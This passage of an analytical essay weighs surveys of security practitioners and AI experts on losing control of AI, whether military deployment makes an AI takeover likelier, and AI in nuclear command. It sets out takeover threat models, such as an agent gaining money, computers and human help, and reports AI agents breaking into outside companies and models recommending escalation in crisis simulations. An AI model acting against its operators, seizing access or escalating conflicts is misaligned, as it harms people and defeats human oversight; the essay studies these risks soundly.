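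IST's own publicity overstates the result. According to the press release, 33% of respondents "expected that scenario to occur", but 33% is the median probability respondents gave it. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, as calling respondents "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control, although the median respondent thought this would probably not happen.

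In the survey's most quoted result, 61% of those who answered both questions rated the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both. Of these, 25 put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 9 put it in the same range. Those 34 people make up 31% of the whole sample, although the foreword refers to "a majority of respondents".

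The nine people are also a doubtful case, because somebody who thinks the risk is 0.2% and would accept 0.8% would answer "below 1%" to both questions and be counted as at the limit. The result also partly reflects how strict the limits were. The largest group of respondents (35%) would accept only a risk below 1%, and a further 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. The finding does show that many people who have worked inside the US government think the country is taking more risk than it should, but it is weaker evidence that they expect the harm to occur.

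### The military uses that worry them

When respondents ranked the three greatest threats from AI to US national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second, at 51%. Security flaws in AI systems tied at 39% with humans gradually ceding agency to AI, which is a slow form of losing control over it. The public also put human misuse first in Quinnipiac University's September poll.

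On a separate question about military use of AI, the top concern was that AI would speed up operational decisions beyond what human commanders can follow, which 62% placed in their top three. Fully autonomous lethal systems ranked second. The possibility that an adversary's AI would erode American technological superiority ranked third, and that concern is a reason to adopt more military AI. Only 2% saw no significant opportunities for AI in the US military, and 73% named cyber defence as one of the greatest. As in the nine-country survey, the same people can worry about AI and support its military use.

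Respondents also chose which uses of AI should be forbidden to prevent escalation or large-scale harm.

| Proposed red line | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not autonomously control nuclear command systems | 89% |
| AI must not start military actions that could lead to escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
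| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorization | 56% |
| No use of AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support for red lines is greatest where a single mistake could kill millions. Autonomous weapons came second in the ranking of military worries but second to last in this table. The public looks stricter, since 72% of Americans in ARI's March poll wanted a human operator to approve lethal force by an AI system. The comparison is rough, because an expert who objects to autonomous weapons but doesn't think they cause escalation would have had no reason to choose that red line here.

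Of the 42 people who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons, half found it concerning to integrate current and near-term AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders, while 21% viewed it positively. The two leading risks, each placed in the top three by 62% of respondents, were wrong or ambiguous recommendations from AI and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, especially under time pressure.

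These respondents most feared an accident. Their written answers described a false warning during a crisis, or a launch based on "errant data". One worried that a weaker state would build an automatic retaliation system that malfunctions. All of these are failures to control weapons, but in most of these scenarios people believe an AI that is wrong, and the AI does not need to resist its operators.

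### Whether they connect the two worries

IST did not ask whether military use makes a general loss of control more likely. It asked about loss of control and warfare in separate sections, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not compare individual respondents' answers across the two, either in their findings or in the appendix's extra charts. The published totals still allow some inferences.

If 87% saw at least a 10% chance of losing control and only 56% chose a red line forbidding lethal autonomy without human authorization, then at least 31% saw that risk but did not choose the red line (87 − 56), assuming everybody answered both questions. These people apparently do not regard autonomous weapons as a main route to losing control of AI. Some, however, may see the danger but reject a ban because they expect rivals to ignore it.

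Respondents were also asked what kinds of AI to develop, with a choice between high and low autonomy and between a general and a narrow purpose. Highly autonomous systems with a narrow purpose were the first choice of 28%, while only 10% chose highly autonomous general-purpose systems. Most autonomous weapons today have a narrow purpose, whereas a system capable of a takeover would almost certainly be general-purpose. The question was about AI as a whole, so respondents may not have had weapons in mind. But the answers suggest that many experts worry more about autonomy when it is combined with a general purpose.

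In their written comments, respondents who wrote about losing control of AI described misaligned objectives and the slow erosion of oversight. One feared that people would not know what they had outsourced to AI or which "human skills atrophied". Those who wrote about autonomous weapons were concerned that people would use them to kill cheaply. One compared autonomous antipersonnel weapons to weapons of mass destruction and wrote that "we don't generally sell WMDs in supermarkets".

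The two sets of comments share a concern about over-reliance. A commander who cannot keep up with a targeting program, a president who trusts a false warning and an agency that has forgotten how to work without AI have all let a machine's judgment replace their own. Some respondents also thought that poor cybersecurity could enable hostile manipulation and a loss of control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, which draws on expert meetings about military, nuclear, cyber and biological dangers, concludes that AI risk arises from interactions between such fields. The Future of Life Institute co-organized those meetings, so they are not independent support for IST's findings, but they do show that some specialists see military AI as part of a larger problem.

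Respondents seem to see the military dangers and the general loss of control as separate worries, both rooted in people's deference to machines. IST has invited researchers to analyse its data further, and they could check whether those most worried about military AI also gave the highest probabilities of losing control. With only 111 respondents, they could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.26 or more. They would also need to account for the kind of general unease about AI seen in the Clearer Thinking survey.

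The reasons respondents gave for changing their views support the rival explanation, that fear grows with AI's capabilities. Several wrote that they had shortened their forecasts in recent months because capabilities were arriving faster and control felt less assured. The median best guess for human-level AI was 2032. In the report's summary of these comments, no respondent attributes the change to a military deployment, although the survey began soon after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the first strikes on Iran. However, Anthropic had also announced its model Claude Mythos just before the survey began, which may have made respondents think first of capability.

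The summer's AI incidents cannot have influenced the answers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its agents had broken into outside companies. The survey had closed six days earlier. One passage in IST's report is therefore misleading when it describes respondents as answering amid "some of the most serious AI incidents to date". Tkeshelashvili says in the press release that the incidents came later and is "sure they would have influenced the results". That is a guess, but IST could test it by asking the same people the same questions again.

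Even before the incidents, specialists were unsure whether people could stop a runaway system. Of the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity section, none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI that exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. About half said regaining control depended entirely on how the system was built.

### What AI experts expect

The newest large set of forecasts from AI experts dates from the same weeks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a round held between 19 May and 10 June 2026 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. Two of the institute's staff co-wrote the IST report. The AI experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. They gave estimates for a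 slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If AI capabilities advance faster, the experts' estimates of the risk are about twelve times higher for 2030 and five times higher for the later dates. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

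Military systems matter more in the panel's forecasts of smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, compared with the public's median of 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. A bad bus crash or a single air strike can kill about fifty people, so an expert could consider military AI quite likely to cause such an event without expecting it to lead to a takeover.

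The institute varied only the speed of progress, so these forecasts cannot show that military use matters less than capability for the larger catastrophe. The experts' forecasts might also have differed greatly between a world in which armies rely heavily on AI and one in which they hardly use it, but the institute did not ask them to compare the two.

The rapid scenario now looks more relevant than it did when the panel began. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The median expert then gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science reported that month. A single early success does not discredit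 every forecast, but it makes the low numbers in the slow column less reassuring.

AI experts also seem at least as worried about mass death as the national-security practitioners are. The median IST respondent put the chance of a catastrophe with 10 million deaths by 2050 below 5%. The AI experts' median was 5%, if progress is rapid, for the death of a tenth of the world's population, which is about 80 times as many people. If close knowledge of military AI were the main source of the fear, the practitioners should be clearly more afraid.

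For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the experts named national security as one of the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risks over the next five years, though the harm need not come from the armed forces' own systems.

Older surveys show that researchers worried about extreme outcomes before the recent military uses of AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that experts saw about a one-in-three chance that the development of superintelligent AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10%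 chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, reports in its *FAQ* that at least 95% of respondents received and answered each of the two types of question that mentioned extinction, although some critics thought only a handful of people had answered them. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, makes a criticism more relevant to military AI in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He objects that the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. A researcher who pictured a war between automated armies could have given the same number as one who pictured a rebellious chatbot.

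In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The researchers overwhelmingly opposed colleagues working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were less opposed to other military uses, particularly logistics. Unlike many of the Americans surveyed in 2018, they had little trust in national militaries to handle AI in the public interest. The survey is now old, and it measured which work researchers thought acceptable, not whether they feared losing control of AI.

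### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter had 1,324 signatories when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it a few days later.

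The letter's signatories worry about the speed of AI development. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems design better AI systems, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, leaving people less time to test it and fix problems. They warn of a "real risk" that development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing progress in case the world needs them, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

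The open letter that the blogger thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* does not mention armies or weapons. This omission is weak evidence of what the signatories fear, because organizers of open letters leave out whatever might deter people from signing. Thezvi praises the letter for being vague about the worst dangers so that people with different views could sign. Nate Soares, who was very explicit about the same dangers in his Harvard talk, called this vagueness "softpedaling". The signatories were petitioning the US government, so they may also have had good reason not to mention the Pentagon.

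The signatories' personal comments are better evidence, since each person could write what they liked. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied all 70 public comments from the first day. They are mostly about the pace of progress, competition between companies and AI that improves itself. A few mention cyberattacks or biological and nuclear dangers, but none names an autonomous weapon or a military deployment. Nearly half of the first day's 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, which had fought the Pentagon over autonomous weapons five months earlier, but no commenter gave that dispute as a reason for signing.

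The comments are a limited measure of what researchers fear. People commenting on a letter about automated research will naturally write about automated research, and most signatories wrote nothing. First-day signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff, according to an estimate that thezvi quotes, so the letter cannot show how common the fear is in these companies. The comments do show how people who have the fear explain it without being given a list of reasons.

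Only one comment mentions OpenAI's break-in, although the news had broken a week earlier. For most of these insiders, the incident was apparently not the main reason to worry. They had watched the models improve, and several wrote that the pace had surprised them.

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, makes the comment that comes closest to a military concern. Zhao considers a "geopolitical arms race with China" a much larger threat than competition between American companies, and fears that it will lead governments and developers to take excessive risks, up to "the general disempowerment of humanity". In this account, the rivalry is dangerous because it pushes countries to build and release powerful AI too quickly, whether or not any army uses it.

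## Whether military deployment is a good reason to fear an AI takeover

Polls can't show whether military deployment makes an AI takeover more likely, though people often assume it does. *It’s Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), by Rebecca Gordon, is about drones but opens with the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems. Those agents had no weapons, and a drone that hunts tanks cannot hack a company, so readers need a reason to think that the danger of one is relevant to the other.

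Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Armed forces give AI systems authority over the use of force.
2. Competition between states and the speed of war lead them to remove human checks.
3. An AI system with that authority could act against human control on a large scale.
4. Military deployment therefore makes an AI takeover more likely.

The first two premises have fairly good support, at least as descriptions of American plans. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, Secretary Pete Hegseth orders work on AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough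 outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend, but Hegseth does not define it and may have meant agreement among the department's offices.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success by how fast it adopts AI rather than whether the AI is reliable. This is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also asks for measures of "mission impact", but speed of deployment is to be a focus of the monthly reports to senior officials. The strategy is only a plan, and commanders may have been more careful in practice.

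The premise about acting against human control on a large scale is much harder to support, because it depends on what kind of system has the authority.

### A drone and an agent

Suppose two AI systems begin to act against the people who run them. One is a drone that picks its own targets and can do nothing else. The other is a general-purpose agent that has no weapons, only a computer with an internet connection, but can plan, write code and persuade people.

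The drone can kill whoever is in range until it explodes or its battery runs out. A swarm could kill far more. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, a post from the Future of Life Institute, estimates that small antipersonnel drones could cost $100 each to make, or $400 per death after allowing for delivery and failures. At that rate, killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. The death toll would be comparable to that of a nuclear strike on a city, but the survivors would regain control once the batteries ran out, because the swarm could not build more drones or persuade a mechanic to recharge it.

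The agent cannot hurt anybody directly, but if its general ability is great enough, it could earn money, get access to more computers and win people's help, including that of people who have weapons. The drone's weapon does not give it general ability. A takeover requires keeping control of a world full of people who want it back, and only the agent could conceivably do that.

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) makes a similar contrast, arguing that ethicists who study military AI have concentrated on physical weapons, to which people can add physical controls and overrides, and have paid too little attention to loss of control. The paper is about software agents that armed forces might use for cyberattacks. These agents would be military AI, but they resemble the agent in the thought experiment much more than they resemble the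 drone.

Three properties explain the difference between the drone and the agent. Ability is what a system can do at its best. Inclination is what it tends to do in practice, including whether it tends to act against its operators. Access is what it can reach and what people allow it to do there. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) further divides access into the setting, the resources a system can reach and its permissions. For example, an AI system that can open a social media site but is not allowed to post there has the resource but not the permission.

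| System | Ability | Inclination to resist control | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Narrow | None, though it may malfunction | Its own explosive |
| Agent without weapons | Broad | Uncertain | Computers and people it can reach online |
| Agent in command of drones | Broad | Uncertain | The same, plus weapons |

Military deployment mainly changes what an AI model can access. It does not make the model more intelligent or more likely to rebel, although training it to deceive enemies might conceivably affect how it tends to behave. The change in access also varies widely. Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that transliterates archive documents for the military with one that works in targeting, and only the second is a high-stakes deployment. They add that malfunctions in high-stakes settings are likely to have worse consequences, though they are not necessarily more common.

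A takeover needs all three properties, so how much the extra access matters depends on the other two. In a made-up example, there is a 20% chance that some AI system has the ability to take over, and a 10% chance that such a system would be inclined to try. If it had a 50% chance of getting enough access, the risk of a takeover would be 1% (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5). If military deployment raised the chance of access to 75%, the risk would be 1.5%.

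But suppose the system was so capable that it had a 95% chance of getting access without an army's help. Deployment that raised this chance to 98% would increase the risk only from 1.9% to 1.96%. And if no system had the ability, the risk would be zero, however many weapons armies automated. Deployment therefore matters most for systems of intermediate ability, which could exploit an arsenal if they had one but could not get one by themselves.

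### The case for a link

Some weapons already use AI to select targets. The Russian Lancet loitering munition reportedly has AI-based targeting, and Russian forces have used it widely in Ukraine, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025).

Autonomous weapons could make a takeover easier because they need fewer people. A person or AI system trying to seize a country by force needs soldiers who will obey, and soldiers sometimes refuse. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* points out that the harm autonomous weapons can do depends on how many there are, not on how many people are available to operate them. If much of an army no longer needed soldiers, whoever controlled its software would control the army. This is probably the best reason to connect autonomous weapons with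 AI takeover, though it applies at least as well to takeover by a human dictator.

Another argument concerns arms races. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one country's new military AI pressures others to match it quickly. Each government may then hand over more decisions to AI than it would like, for fear that a rival will do so first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of this reasoning. It states that the likelihood and severity of a loss of control depend heavily on where and how people deploy AI, and that competition can discourage them from paying for safeguards.

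*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this case. It covers civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts in which great powers do not fight each other directly. Such wars could lead people to deploy AI before making it safe. A government worn down by years of fighting might also let AI systems take over intelligence and administrative work that it no longer has the staff to do. Outsiders might not notice a system going wrong inside a war zone, and might have no safe way to reach it and shut it down.

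However, Kempkey and colleagues call this argument the most speculative part of their paper and decline to put numbers on it. It applies only if the people fighting these wars can obtain highly capable AI. They also give good reasons to doubt it. War could make commanders more cautious about unpredictable systems, because a weapon they can't control can lose a battle. Making systems safe might barely reduce their performance, which would leave no reason to neglect safety. They are also unsure whether these conflicts add much to the pressure that ordinary competition over AI would create anyway.

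The speed of automated fighting is another concern, and the Future of Life Institute's post explains why this problem might get worse as weapons improve. Commanders want their weapons to behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit predictable behaviour. Designers therefore have a reason to build fast, unpredictable weapons for fighting other autonomous weapons. Two such forces could react to each other in ways that neither side planned, before anyone could intervene. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares this to market crashes, though the losses in a crash are only financial.

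This is a good argument that autonomous weapons could start or widen a war. It is a weaker argument about takeover, because the weapons would destroy each other and no AI system would gain power. At most, a disastrous war might contribute to a takeover indirectly, by leaving governments weak enough to rely on AI for work that people used to do.

The strongest current evidence for a link is that general-purpose models are entering military use, which brings AI agents closer to weapons. Hegseth's strategy would give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models at all classification levels, and calls for new models to be available within 30 days of their public release. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes the plan to put Grok, a commercial language model, on classified networks as a shift in who has authority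 to make decisions.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military AI will have the same weaknesses as any other AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) goes further and claims that alignment failures turn from inconveniences into "existential threats" in military settings. This is too strong as a general claim. A targeting program that mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier causes a tragedy, but it does not threaten humanity's existence. The claim is more plausible for a highly capable agent with authority over many weapons, which the US military is not publicly known to have deployed.

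### The case against a link

In August 2026 the New York Times reported that an autonomous drone had killed three civilians in Ukraine. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, discusses the attack in *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (Jacobin, 2026). He writes that Russian forces fired the drone towards a petrol station, and that it recognized the propane tanks and tried to crash into them. People had chosen the type of target, the station and the moment to fire. Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous. He considers the civilian deaths more novel than the technology, since Israel's Harpy drone has long been able to find and attack radars by itself.

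Sparrow also describes a more sophisticated weapon, an American anti-ship missile that identifies the most valuable ship in a group. When one missile has destroyed that ship, the next targets the second most valuable. This involves more choice than the drone had, but the missile can still only sink ships, and making it better at that would not bring it closer to a takeover.

The likely harms of such weapons are mistakes, unintended escalation and deliberate misuse. Stix and colleagues classify losses of control by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. They class an AI system that escalates a conflict until two sides bomb each other as a "bounded" loss of control, because in most cases people could eventually contain the damage or it would stay within one region. They reserve the "strict" category for permanent catastrophes such as human extinction.

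Most published accounts of how people might lose control of AI do not depend on armies. Of the 12 scenarios that Stix and colleagues found concrete enough to plot on a graph, they identify only two that involve military deployment. This count does not measure probability, since writers may have found other settings easier to write about, but it does show that specialists can describe many ways a disaster could happen without a weapon.

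If every army gave up AI, companies would still be building capable agents and connecting them to banks, power grids and their own research, so the risk from the agent in the thought experiment would remain. AI experts also give much higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe when they assume faster progress.

Defenders of the link can reply that armies also speed up AI progress through money and political pressure, so military demand would increase AI's ability as well as its access. In the United States, however, commercial progress currently seems to drive military adoption more than the reverse. Hegseth describes commercial innovation as the fuel of the military race and wants to take advantage of hundreds of billions of dollars in private investment. The military asks for models within a month of their public release, so it is following the companies. Rivalry between governments could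 still discourage them from regulating those companies, but that could happen without any military deployment.

Military deployment is a poor reason to fear an AI takeover when the system is a narrow weapon, and a better reason when it is a general-purpose agent with real authority over force. The general argument for fearing deployment seems stronger than it is because "deployment" covers both of these, as well as software that scans archives.

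### Whether talk of takeover distracts from civilian harm

Some critics object to the whole discussion. Jacobin published the interview with Sparrow during the alarm of September 2026, and complained in its introduction that debates about a future AI apocalypse overlook the people whom AI weapons are killing now. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* similarly argues that researchers have given autonomous weapons little attention compared with superintelligence, even though the danger these weapons pose to international stability is nearer and requires fewer assumptions about future technology.

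The critics are right that concern about the deaths doesn't depend on a speculative argument. A general who wants to avoid scrutiny might also prefer a debate about superintelligence to one about a recent air strike. But neither work shows that concern about takeover has reduced concern about civilians. The Clearer Thinking survey gives some reason to doubt that it has, since people who worried more about one danger from AI tended to worry more about the others.

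The Future of Life Institute wrote its post in response to effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good, because many of them seemed to think autonomous weapons unimportant compared with larger risks. The institute argues that a treaty on these weapons would be practice for governing much more capable AI. It would involve the same rival states and the same temptation to race, but few members of the public or AI researchers defend the weapons. In November 2026, states failed to agree even to negotiate binding rules, which suggests that the practice is harder than the institute expected.

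Concerns about civilian harm and an AI takeover overlap in places. *AI Weapons and the Danger of Losing Human Control* (Overton, 2026), written for Action on Armed Violence, a group concerned with harm to civilians, connects AI systems that people cannot understand with both civilian protection and human control. Giving commanders enough time to question a program's recommendations would help with both. Other measures would help with only one. More accurate target recognition could save civilians without making a takeover less likely. A ban on antipersonnel drones would not affect an agent that plans campaigns on a classified network.

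### Nuclear command

With nuclear weapons, a small loss of control could cause a catastrophe without any takeover. For example, a president might believe a false warning from an AI system, the kind of accident that worried the national-security experts, and start a war that could kill billions of people. The system would not need general ability or any inclination to resist, only access to a person who can order a launch.

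Even a small increase in the chance of such a war would matter a great deal. The Future of Life Institute's post cites estimates of between 0.5% and 20% for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and assumes that it would kill 1 to 7 billion people in the first year. If autonomous weapons raised the chance by a tenth of its current value, the expected number of deaths would rise by between 500,000 (0.1 × 0.005 × 1 billion) and 140 million (0.1 × 0.2 × 7 billion). Even the low figure is well above the post's upper estimate of how many soldiers such weapons could save, which is in the tens of thousands. The increase of a tenth is an assumption, however, and the weapons might have a much smaller effect.

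Stix and colleagues would reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits or safeguards. Governments mostly agree. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use the weapons. Language models could still influence the assessments and options that leaders see.

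Jensen and colleagues tested what such models might recommend. Experts in international relations wrote 76 crisis scenarios, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered each version five times, choosing between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Google's Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, in 58%. The inconsistency may be more worrying than the averages. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts, so an official who asked the same question twice could get different advice. The scenarios have no correct answers, and a threat may sometimes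 be sensible, so the percentages do not measure how often the models were wrong.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opposing model de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence. Payne also built in random accidents that replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

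The models played against each other with assigned leadership styles and a winner at the end, a setup that may have rewarded aggression. No human adviser could object, and the companies have since released newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but it won 75% of games with a deadline, partly by escalating suddenly near the end. A model that seems cautious when tested without time pressure could therefore give much more dangerous advice to a leader with only minutes to decide.
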